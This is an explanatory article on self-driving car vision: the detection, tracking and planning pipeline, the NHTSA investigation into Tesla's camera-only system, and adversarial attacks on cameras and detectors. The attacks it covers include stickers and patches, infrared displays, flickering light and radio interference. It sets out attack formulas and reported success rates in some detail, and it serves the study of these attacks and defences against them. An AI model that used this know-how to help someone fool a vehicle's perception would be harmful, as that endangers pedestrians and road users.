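# Computer vision in self-driving cars: how detection, segmentation and control fit together, and where each stage can fail

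## What does a self-driving car's vision system do, and who might attack it?

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software needs a new description of the road many times a second, and the vision system supplies it. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of the security of these systems, Gupta and Passerone (2026) use "vision system" to include the sensors, the software that processes their data, and the interfaces that pass the results to planning and control. The processing stage, called perception, turns sensor data into a description of the scene. Every later stage relies almost entirely on that description.

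### From a camera frame to the brakes

In the classic design, separate programs run in sequence, each using the previous one's output. Some newer cars replace much of this chain with an end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a zebra crossing 40 metres ahead, and a woman is walking across the pavement towards the kerb.

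The first stage is sensing. The camera focuses light onto a chip and produces a grid of pixels, each typically with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves a little under half a metre between frames. Many cars also carry radar, which measures distance and speed, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Software cleans and synchronises these streams and may combine them into one description of the scene, a step called sensor fusion. The output is still only numbers, with no labels to show which of them represent a person.

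A detector, which is a trained neural network, then takes the frame and outputs a list of objects. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle or 3D box that marks where the object is), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, say 0.9 out of 1. Developers set a threshold, and the system drops entries that score below it. A person can therefore be missing from the list because her score is too low, even if the network doesn't mistake her for anything else.

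Semantic segmentation usually runs alongside detection, on the same frame. It assigns every pixel a class, such as road, kerb or pedestrian, and passes on a map of these labels with the same shape as the image. The detector's box locates the woman in the image, and the label map adds that she is standing on pavement and that the painted stripes begin a few metres from her feet. Related software finds the lane lines.

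The steps so far describe a single instant. Tracking software matches the new box to boxes from earlier frames and keeps a track, which is a record of one object's position and speed over many frames. In this example, the track shows a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, moving towards the kerb at 1.4 metres a second. Meanwhile, localization software works out where the car is, often using a stored map.

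Prediction software uses the track to estimate where the woman will be over the next few seconds. By its estimate, she will be on the crossing in about two seconds, while the car would get there in about three at its present speed. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, combines this forecast with the lane and the traffic rules. It outputs a trajectory, a series of timed positions and speeds, which here brings the car to a gentle stop just before the stripes. The controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car slows, and the sequence repeats with the next frame, in which the woman appears slightly larger and slightly further along.

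### Who is driving

The effect of an error in this chain depends a good deal on whether a person is watching the road. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the usual scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, the car gives warnings or intervenes briefly, for instance with emergency braking. A level 1 system continuously handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both. At levels 0 to 2, the person is the driver and must monitor the road throughout. At level 3, the system drives, but the person must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and level 5 would need none on any road in any conditions.

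Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, while levels 4 and 5 are driverless operation. People call both "self-driving", which causes confusion, and product names have added to it. Tesla still calls its level 2 system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, but renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. NHTSA states on its website that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

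The driverless cars now on the road are taxis that companies run inside mapped zones. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported in September 2026 that it served 15 US cities and provided more than half a million trips a week (*Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*). That is plausible given state data, from which Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was in 30 cities by October, including some where it is only testing, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. It operates without drivers in Shenzhen and Dubai. Tesla's Robotaxi covers small zones in six US metropolitan areas, and in the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes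 unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, adds that Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the second quarter of 2027, at first only within those zones.

If an attacker fools a level 2 car, an alert driver may still intervene, but a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to do so.

### How a network learns, and how an attacker reverses the process

The detector and the segmentation software are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a network to label images, developers collect pictures and have people label each one correctly. The network takes a picture and outputs a probability for every possible label. A formula called the loss gives a higher score the lower the probability of the correct label. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether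 a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it. After training on many pictures, the network also labels new ones well, provided they resemble the training set. Detectors and segmentation networks learn the same way, with a loss that also covers the position of each box or the label of each pixel.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The standard definition uses the same ingredients as training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

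$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's parameters and *L* the loss. The attacker searches *S*, the set of changes they are able or willing to make, for the change *δ* that makes the loss as large as possible. The attack uses the same calculus as training, but it keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower it.

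In laboratory work, *S* often allows each pixel to change by only a tiny amount, so that a person would notice nothing. On a street, the attacker can't change individual pixels, so *S* instead allows any colours, but only within a printed rectangle. This printed pattern, placed in the scene, is called an adversarial patch. It can be visible because passers-by may take it for graffiti or an advert.

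Attacks work on networks that do very well on ordinary pictures partly because ordinary training only minimizes the average loss on pictures like those in the training set. It doesn't limit the loss on inputs that rarely occur by chance, and attackers look for those inputs.

Tiny changes to an image can also add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, starting with a simple model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by a tiny amount *ε*, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the changes push the total the same way. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the total moves by *εmn*. In a picture with a million input values, shifting each by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an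 ordinary image file can record, moves the total as far as shifting about 3,900 values across their full range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are of similar size, they would typically move the total about as far as four full-range shifts.

Real networks are not simple sums, but designers build them largely from near-linear pieces because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the same trick would therefore work on them, and it did. A change about the size of that smallest step made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the day, mislabel a photograph. They also tried adding random noise to the training pictures as a defense, but it made almost no difference. On handwritten digits, with a much larger change allowed, a network trained without noise got 89.4% of the adversarial examples wrong, while the two networks trained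 with noise got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong.

Linearity probably doesn't fully explain the weakness, since Mądry and colleagues found successful alterations that ran against the direction the linear account predicts. The weakness has persisted since the networks of 2014. The attacks that Gupta and Passerone collect in 2026 extend to the current generation of detectors, which merge several cameras into a single view from above.

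### What an attacker knows, wants and can reach

An attacker needs the network's parameters to solve that maximisation directly. An attack that uses this knowledge is called white-box, and one made without knowing the inside of the model is called black-box. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has part of the information, such as the confidence scores. White-box attacks are easier to study, and they made up two thirds of the attacks reviewed in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving software. Attackers are unlikely to have the parameters of a company's private model, but white-box attacks are more plausible against openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose code anyone can download.

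Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can build an adversarial example on their own model and use it against the unknown one. This is called a transfer attack. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one altered picture often fools several networks with different designs and different training data. The likely reason is that networks that learn the same task rely on similar patterns, so a change that fools one tends to fool the others. Attacks can lose strength when transferred, however. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on small photographs. It still labelled 46% of them correctly against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

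Attacks on detectors also differ in how they change the list of detected objects. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a pedestrian with a patch on their clothing. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there. Gupta and Passerone describe posters on the road surface that produce phantom obstacles, and electronic displays that show fake pedestrians.

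Researchers describe potential attackers more by the access they need than by their motives. Gupta and Passerone name three points of attack: the training data, the model and its input. Tampering with the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the finished network works normally until a chosen trigger comes into view. In one case that Shen and colleagues cite, the trigger was on a roadside billboard. The attacker must be inside the developer's supply chain or able to slip images into a dataset the developer uses. Attacking the model means breaking into the car's computer or the company's servers to alter the software or the messages between its parts, or to copy the network. An attacker with a stolen copy can inspect the network's internals and so mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one.

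Many more people could attack a vision system's input than its training data or model, because anyone who can reach the street can tamper with the input. Some attacks need only a sticker or a poster, while others need a projector or a laser aimed at a sensor. Only about one in nine of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey relied on access to the inside of the system.

Shen and colleagues also sort attacks by the attacker's goal. One goal is to cause a crash, which might happen if a vehicle ahead disappears from the list of objects or the car misreads its lane. Another is to make the car break a traffic rule. If the attacker hides a stop sign, for example, the car may drive through the junction, perhaps with no harm beyond a fine and bad publicity. A third is to strand the car behind a phantom obstacle or at a permanently red light, blocking traffic. A few attacks instead target private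 data, such as the car's location.

These aims concern the whole car, while the formula above concerns a single network, and success against one does not guarantee success against the other. Component-level success means the attacked model gives the wrong output, which researchers usually count frame by frame. System-level success means the car does the wrong thing, such as passing a stop line. Suppose a patch hides the woman at the crossing for five frames while she is 40 metres away. All five frames count as component-level successes, but the tracking software may keep estimating her position during the gap, and the car may stop where it would have stopped without the patch. If the patch hides her in every frame until the car is ten metres away, the car will brake too late.

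Finding out which of the two will happen requires a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, where the car's actions change what its sensors pick up next. A recorded video can't show this because its frames stay the same whatever the software does.

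## How can the camera image itself fail?

A camera frame can be wrong before any neural network receives it. Light passes through the air and a lens to a chip, where it builds up charge, and the camera sends the resulting image as numbers over a cable. Weather, dirt or an attacker can spoil the image at each of these steps. If fog hides a woman at a crossing from the camera, the detector can't find her in the image.

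### Air and lens

The lens focuses the light from each direction onto its own spot on the chip. Fog does its damage earlier, in the air. Droplets scatter some of the woman's light away from the camera and scatter light from the sky and the headlights towards it, so her image fades into an even grey. In uniform daytime fog, the contrast *C* that remains at distance *d* is roughly

$$C = C_0\, e^{-3d/V}$$

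Here *C₀* is the pedestrian's contrast against the background from close up, and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps about 30% of her contrast. If the visibility halves, she keeps 9%. Dust and smoke have much the same effect.

Mud or water on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blur that stays in the same part of the frame while the scene moves. An attacker with physical access to the car can imitate this by putting a sticker on the lens, a method that *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) lists among earlier attacks.

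Using a projector requires no access to the car, because the projector changes the scene. Its light adds to the light that a wall, road or sign already reflects, and the camera records the result. People can also see the projection, but the main obstacle is daylight. An office projector that spreads 3,000 lumens over two square metres gives 1,500 lux, while direct sun can give 100,000, so the projected picture is barely visible until dusk.

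### Exposure

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, one per pixel, each of which gathers charge in proportion to the light it receives during the exposure. Once a photodiode is full, its pixel stays at the maximum value however much more light arrives. Low sun saturates whole regions of the sensor this way, and light reflecting inside the lens adds a pale haze to the rest of the image. The camera can shorten the exposure, but then a pedestrian in the shade may come out nearly black. A strong lamp or laser aimed at the lens has the same effects, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the neural network. The main difficulty is keeping a narrow beam on a small lens in a moving car.

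In the dark, the problem is too little light. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel collects varies by about the square root of the average count. That variation is about 1% for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons, but about 10% for one that collects 100, and noise at that level can easily hide a dark coat against a dark road.

A longer exposure gathers more light but increases motion blur. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees from side to side, or about 38 pixels per degree. If the car turns at 30 degrees a second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the image sideways by about 12 pixels, nearly half the width of a pedestrian 40 metres away, who is about 27 pixels wide.

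Camera chips also respond to near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of human vision. A filter can block it, but some driver-assistance systems use infrared-sensitive cameras for a better picture at night. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used this sensitivity to attack traffic sign recognition. They mounted a small spinning display with infrared lights in front of a sign. A person sees the sign through a nearly transparent disc, while the camera records a red or purple pattern on it. The attack is black-box, so the team tried many positions for the display in simulation and chose those that most often produced a wrong label. They tested the display on two real signs with 12 models, at distances of up to 20 metres and in varying light, and reported high success rates.

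The attack works only if the attacker can mount hardware on the sign and the car's camera lacks an infrared filter. The exposure must also last for at least one full turn of the display, which for typical cameras limits the attack to dim light. A car that brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, so it would start braking for a stop sign before it came within the tested range. From 30 km/h it needs about 12 metres, which is within that range. The tests measured only component-level success, against classifiers that label a picture of a sign without having to find it first.

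Kühr and colleagues propose fitting the filter as a defense, though this would reduce the car's night vision. They also propose software to detect the unnatural tint that infrared light leaves in the image.

### Reading the chip row by row

Most car cameras expose and read one row of pixels after another, a method called rolling shutter. If the camera above takes a sixtieth of a second to work through its 1,080 rows, it captures the bottom row about 17 milliseconds after the top one. A lamp post that moves sideways through the picture during that time appears to lean.

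Many LED lamps switch on and off faster than the eye can follow, which can cause stripes in the camera image. Rows that the camera exposes while the lamp is off come out dark, and the next rows may come out bright. With a short exposure, a working traffic light may look unlit in some frames.

Engineers used this effect to send data from a lamp to a camera before anyone used it for attacks. In 2020, *Invisible Perturbations* adapted the idea to make an image classifier output a label the attacker chose. Its lamp flickered in a pattern that added an adversarial example to the image as stripes. The whole signal had to fit within a single image.

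One wrong image is rarely enough to mislead a moving car, so *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack meant to produce the same wrong label over many consecutive frames. The attacker shines a controlled, flickering light on the sign. The camera records stripes, but a passer-by sees nothing odd. Unless the flicker stays in step with the camera, the stripes drift up or down the sign from frame to frame and may produce a different label each time.

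The attack also gets harder as the car approaches, because the sign grows in the image. A sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 41 rows of the example camera at 40 metres, and the camera reads those rows in about 0.6 milliseconds. At 10 metres the sign covers four times as many rows, so a light with a fixed rhythm puts about four times as many stripes on it. The attack has to work with every stripe pattern between those distances, and the light must also be bright enough to show up in sunlight.

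### Stabilisation, cables and processing

Sound can blur the image from a camera that has a stabiliser. The stabiliser counteracts shaking by measuring the camera's rotation with a motion sensor and shifting the lens or the image the other way. The sensor contains a small vibrating mass, and sound at the right pitch can make that mass move as though the camera were turning. The stabiliser then corrects for a movement that never happened, which blurs the image. Ultrasound can do this without anyone nearby hearing it. Many car cameras sit in rigid mounts with no stabiliser, so this attack doesn't work on them.

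The numbers from the chip still need processing. A photodiode measures only brightness, so the maker covers the grid with coloured filters. In each block of four pixels, one responds to red, one to blue and two to green. Software estimates the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, then may reduce noise and adjust contrast. Even without an attacker, these steps can go wrong. For instance, noise reduction can smooth away a faint, distant figure.

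The cable between chip and processor is another weak point, because any length of metal can act as an aerial. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, explain how a transmitter can create unwanted voltages in the cable and corrupt the pixel values on their way to the processor. The interference can add scattered noisy dots to the picture. It can also wipe out entire rows, after which the software matches the remaining rows to the wrong filters and fills strips of the picture with false colours. The attacker doesn't need a clear view of the camera, since radio waves pass through many materials. In earlier work that the team cites, such attacks sometimes cut the performance of vision software by more than half, and they worked on equipment that met the usual shielding standards.

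Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in a laboratory, using a hobbyist's computer with a small camera and an antenna 5 to 20 centimetres from the target. Doing the same on a road would require fixing the transmitter to the car or finding a way to reach much further.

Covered pixels on the camera's chip can reveal an attack by radio interference. Many chips have a few pixels under a permanent cover, which the camera uses as a reference for black. No light reaches them, so their values should barely change, whatever the scene, but radio interference disturbs them along with the rest of the row. The detector raises an alarm when a covered pixel's value rises above a threshold. If an attack has a probability *p* of staying below the threshold in one row, it has a probability of about *pʳ* of doing so in *r* rows, assuming that the noise in each row is independent. With *p* at 0.9, an attack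 that alters 50 rows goes undetected only about 0.5% of the time.

The same multiplication produces false alarms. If an undisturbed row stays below the threshold 99.9% of the time, a clean frame of 1,000 rows still has a 63% chance of at least one alarm, so the software needs a strict threshold or must wait until several rows exceed it. At the best setting the team measured, the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were each 2.7%. If that rate holds for every frame, the software would raise a false alarm almost every second at 30 frames a second. A car would need to check that the disturbance persists over several frames before acting on it.

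### The Tesla investigation

The best-documented failures of camera images on public roads involve ordinary weather and no attacker. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened an inquiry (PE24031) into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a level 2 system that relies only on cameras. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash led to a reported injury.

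In *Information Request ID PE24031-01*, sent to Tesla in November 2024, NHTSA investigators wrote that drivers might not realise that they had to judge whether conditions suited the system. The investigators asked Tesla for crash data, a history of its software changes and a description of every relevant warning.

The public can't read most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks the agency to keep the marked material secret forever, arguing that competitors could learn from it and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. A later set of answers is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The public therefore knows Tesla's side of the technical argument mainly through NHTSA's summaries.

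On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed the first inquiry and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had listed nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA reported in its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

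According to the summary, Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, and it sent its cars software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. Tesla started work on an update to that software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

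Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance from glare. If the name means that the network works from the chip's raw numbers, before image processing, it could preserve detail that processing would throw away. It could not recover anything from a pixel that is already full, and it would do little about light scattered by fog.

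The new investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for review, according to its opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Another concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter warning seems unlikely to help a driver who has stopped paying attention, though Tesla may have had test results that supported the change.

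Tesla instructs drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, as Tanya Topka, head of the Office of Defects Investigation, reminded the company in a 2025 email. Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have made bolder claims in public. A Tesla post said that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk posted that it "can operate in all conditions". In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether each claim is accurate.

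Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting and the details of the crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As far as the public record shows, the agency had neither closed the case nor announced a recall by early December. It must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, citing Reuters).

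Nine crashes among millions of cars aren't enough to tell whether the system does worse in fog than human drivers. That comparison would require knowing how many miles the system drove in such conditions, and probably a better count of crashes, since Tesla told investigators that gaps in its data kept it from searching for them uniformly. The case is stronger evidence about the warnings, because investigators could check whether and when an alert came in each crash.

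### Detecting that the road is out of view

In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. By 2026, it described it as a failure of the "degradation detection system" to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver. There are good technical reasons to treat this as a separate task, as the newer wording does.

An empty list of detected objects may mean that the road is clear or that fog is hiding a stopped lorry. Confidence scores can't distinguish the two, because the detector only scores objects it has found. Separate software has to check the image itself for whether contrast has dropped sharply, large areas of pixels have reached their maximum value, or a smear stays in place while the scene moves.

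Each kind of failure may need its own check. The covered pixels that reveal radio interference cannot detect fog or glare because no light reaches them. Some problems need no alarm if the car can correct them. NHTSA excludes ordinary rain and darkness from its investigation where wipers and headlights can deal with them, and notes that the camera can adjust its exposure to bright light. The investigation covers the problems that remain after these corrections.

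A trained degradation detector also needs its own examples and its own threshold. NHTSA asked Tesla how many pictures of fog, glare and dust it had used to train and test two versions of this software, and how often each version raised a false alarm or missed a real problem. Developers have a reason to tolerate some misses, because drivers soon ignore or resent a car that keeps warning them or braking for nothing. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags one clear frame in a thousand does so 108 times an hour. Requiring a second of bad frames before warning or braking would remove most of these false alarms, but a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that time.

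Timing is the strongest reason to keep the two tasks separate. Suppose a level 2 car enters fog at 100 km/h and its cameras can detect a stopped vehicle only from 60 metres away. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 42 metres before braking, and hard braking takes another 55. If the car alerts the driver only when it detects the stopped vehicle, the alert comes almost 40 metres too late. The car therefore has to respond to the fog itself, by slowing down or alerting the driver, before any obstacle is visible.

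## How does the car find objects, and how are detectors fooled?

Even in a clear frame, a detector has no advance information about the number, size or position of the objects. Most detectors therefore propose far more boxes than they need and discard nearly all of them. An attacker can make the detector discard a real object's boxes, accept a box where there is no object, or produce so many boxes that sorting them takes too long.

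### From pixels to a list of boxes

The detector first computes features, which are numbers that measure how strongly a visual pattern is present at each place in the image. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, multiplying the pixels at each position by the weights and adding up the products. Training sets the weights. One filter may give high values along vertical edges, another on patches of red. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The result is a stack of coarse feature maps with the same layout as the image.

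From these maps the network predicts candidate boxes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple example, YOLO v2, an older detector whose name stands for "You Only Look Once". It divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, which gives 1,805 candidates per frame, even on an empty road. Each candidate has 85 numbers: four for the box's position and size, one for the probability that it contains any object, and 80 for the probabilities of the classes the network has learned.

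The software multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability to get a confidence score, then drops any candidate that scores below a threshold. A candidate with a 0.9 chance of containing an object and a 0.8 chance that the object is a pedestrian scores 0.72, so the software keeps it at YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25. A candidate with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so the software drops it. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians who are hard to see, but also lets through more boxes around shadows and bins.

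Several candidate boxes usually remain for the same person, because neighbouring cells all detect her. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. Even without an attacker, if two people walk close together, their boxes may overlap so much that NMS deletes one of them as a duplicate.

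The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. A 20-pixel shift lowers it to 0.33.

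YOLO is a one-stage detector, so it predicts boxes and classes together in a single pass through the network. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that probably contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Two-stage designs have traditionally been more accurate but slower, and speed matters in a car.

RT-DETR, one of the faster transformer detectors, has 300 slots called queries. Each query gathers information from across the image and outputs one box with its class probabilities, so RT-DETR can report at most 300 objects. During training, the software pairs every real object with exactly one query and penalises the others for reporting it, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no NMS. Newer YOLO versions such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have also dropped NMS (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, *TrackFlood*, 2026). They still evaluate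 thousands of candidates, but they are likewise trained to give only one per object a high score.

### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the human box is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold, so researchers rank the boxes by score and calculate precision and recall at each point down the list. Suppose the test pictures contain four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes:

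| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results. Here it is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth pedestrian, whom the detector never found, adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes. A missed pedestrian lowers mAP by the same amount whether they are 10 metres ahead or 80 metres away on the far pavement, so a good mAP is weak evidence that any particular braking decision will be right.

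### From a flat box to a place on the road

The planner needs to know where an object is on the road, and a box in an image has no depth. The simplest estimate uses the object's expected size:

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* the camera's focal length in pixels, *H* the object's real height and *h* the height of its box. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall in a box 50 pixels high is 30 metres away. If the centre of the box is 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre, the car is also 3 metres to the right, roughly one lane over.

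A box 5 pixels too tall puts the same car at about 27 metres. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. At 10 metres, 5 extra pixels change the estimate by about 30 centimetres, but at 60 metres they change it by 10 metres.

The estimate also depends on a guess at the object's height. If the software treats every pedestrian as 1.7 metres tall, it places a 1.2-metre-tall child who is 20 metres away at about 28 metres.

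Another method uses the point where the box meets the road. On flat ground, a camera 1.5 metres up sees the road 30 metres ahead at 50 pixels below the horizon. This method requires no guess about the object, but the software must know the camera's exact tilt. If braking tips the car's nose down by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the same point appears to be about 46 metres away.

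Current systems mostly use a network trained to predict 3D boxes directly, each with a position, length, width, height and heading. The network has to infer depth, because a camera doesn't measure it. Several views make this easier, as *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026) notes, because cameras in different places see a nearby object from different directions. But on many cars, neighbouring cameras' views overlap only at the edges.

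*GraphBEV++* (2026) describes how early systems added 3D outputs to an ordinary 2D detector and handled one camera at a time. A later method, "lift and splat", made it possible to merge the views from all the cameras. For each small region of an image, the network estimates how likely each possible distance is, say 70% for 30 metres and 30% for 33. It "lifts" the region's features into space by spreading them along the line of sight in those proportions, then "splats" them onto a flat grid that shows the ground from above. The network then looks for objects in this combined bird's-eye view. Some developers improve the distance estimates by comparing them with lidar measurements during training, so the finished system can drive on cameras alone.

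Other systems work in the opposite direction, starting with a set of queries, one per possible object or one per square of the ground grid. Each query collects features from the matching places in the camera images.

### What a patch attack optimises

To hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, an attacker has to get every stop-sign candidate below the threshold. If a single one of the 1,805 survives, the car still has a stop sign on its list. Eykholt and colleagues therefore designed their pattern to lower the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image. In general terms, the attacker solves

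$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i\, s_i(x, p, t)\Big]$$

where *p* is the pattern, *x* a picture of a street, *t* a set of viewing conditions, and *sᵢ* the score of candidate *i* when the pattern appears in that picture under those conditions. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many pictures and conditions. For an appearing attack, the attacker raises a score instead of lowering it.

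The attacker averages over many views because the car moves, and a pattern optimised for one exact view would probably fail a few frames later. Through the wide-angle camera described above, a sign 75 centimetres across is 25 pixels wide at 30 metres and 150 at 5 metres, so detail that fools the detector close up blurs into flat colour further away. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign looks half as wide. Sun and shade change its colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Faint changes also disappear in print or in the camera, so the marks have to be bold enough for people to see.

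### Stop signs that vanish and signs that aren't there

In the best-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their network labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. The network was a classifier that received pictures already cropped to the sign, so it didn't have to locate the sign first. The result therefore didn't quite show that stickers could fool a self-driving car, although it became famous for that.

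*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still detected the altered signs. The stickers' designers had optimised them to change a label, not to push the scores of a detector's many candidates below the threshold.

A year later, the sticker team optimised new patterns to fool the detector YOLO v2. Outdoors, it missed a stop sign covered by a printed poster in 72.5% of video frames, and one with stickers in 63.5%. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, whose internals the attack hadn't used, in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. The tests covered distances of up to about 9 metres, and a car travelling at even 30 km/h should start braking further away than that.

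*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) extended the range to 25 metres and the viewing angle to 60 degrees, and tested both hiding and appearing attacks on newer detectors. Its hiding attack on YOLO v3 worked better from further away, succeeding in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 metres and 70% between 10 and 15. The appearing attack generally worked better close up. Both results make sense because a nearby object gives the detector more pixels, whether they show a real sign or a fake one. The hiding attack is strong at about the distance where a car must detect a stop sign to brake in time.

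Zhao's team also tested the detector on phone video filmed from inside a car as it drove past their patterns. The attacks fooled it in 60% to 81% of frames at 6 and 30 km/h. Speed made little difference, although 30 km/h is still slow. But in the best stretch of 100 frames, about 3.3 seconds, the success rate was above 90% for most of the patterns, even outdoors. At 30 km/h a car covers 28 metres in that time, which is most of its approach to a sign.

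The attacks varied a lot in how well they worked on detectors other than the one they were built on. Hiding patterns built on Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those built on YOLO v3 mostly fooled other detectors in less than 20%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses could therefore easily develop a pattern on the wrong one.

### Pedestrians and cars

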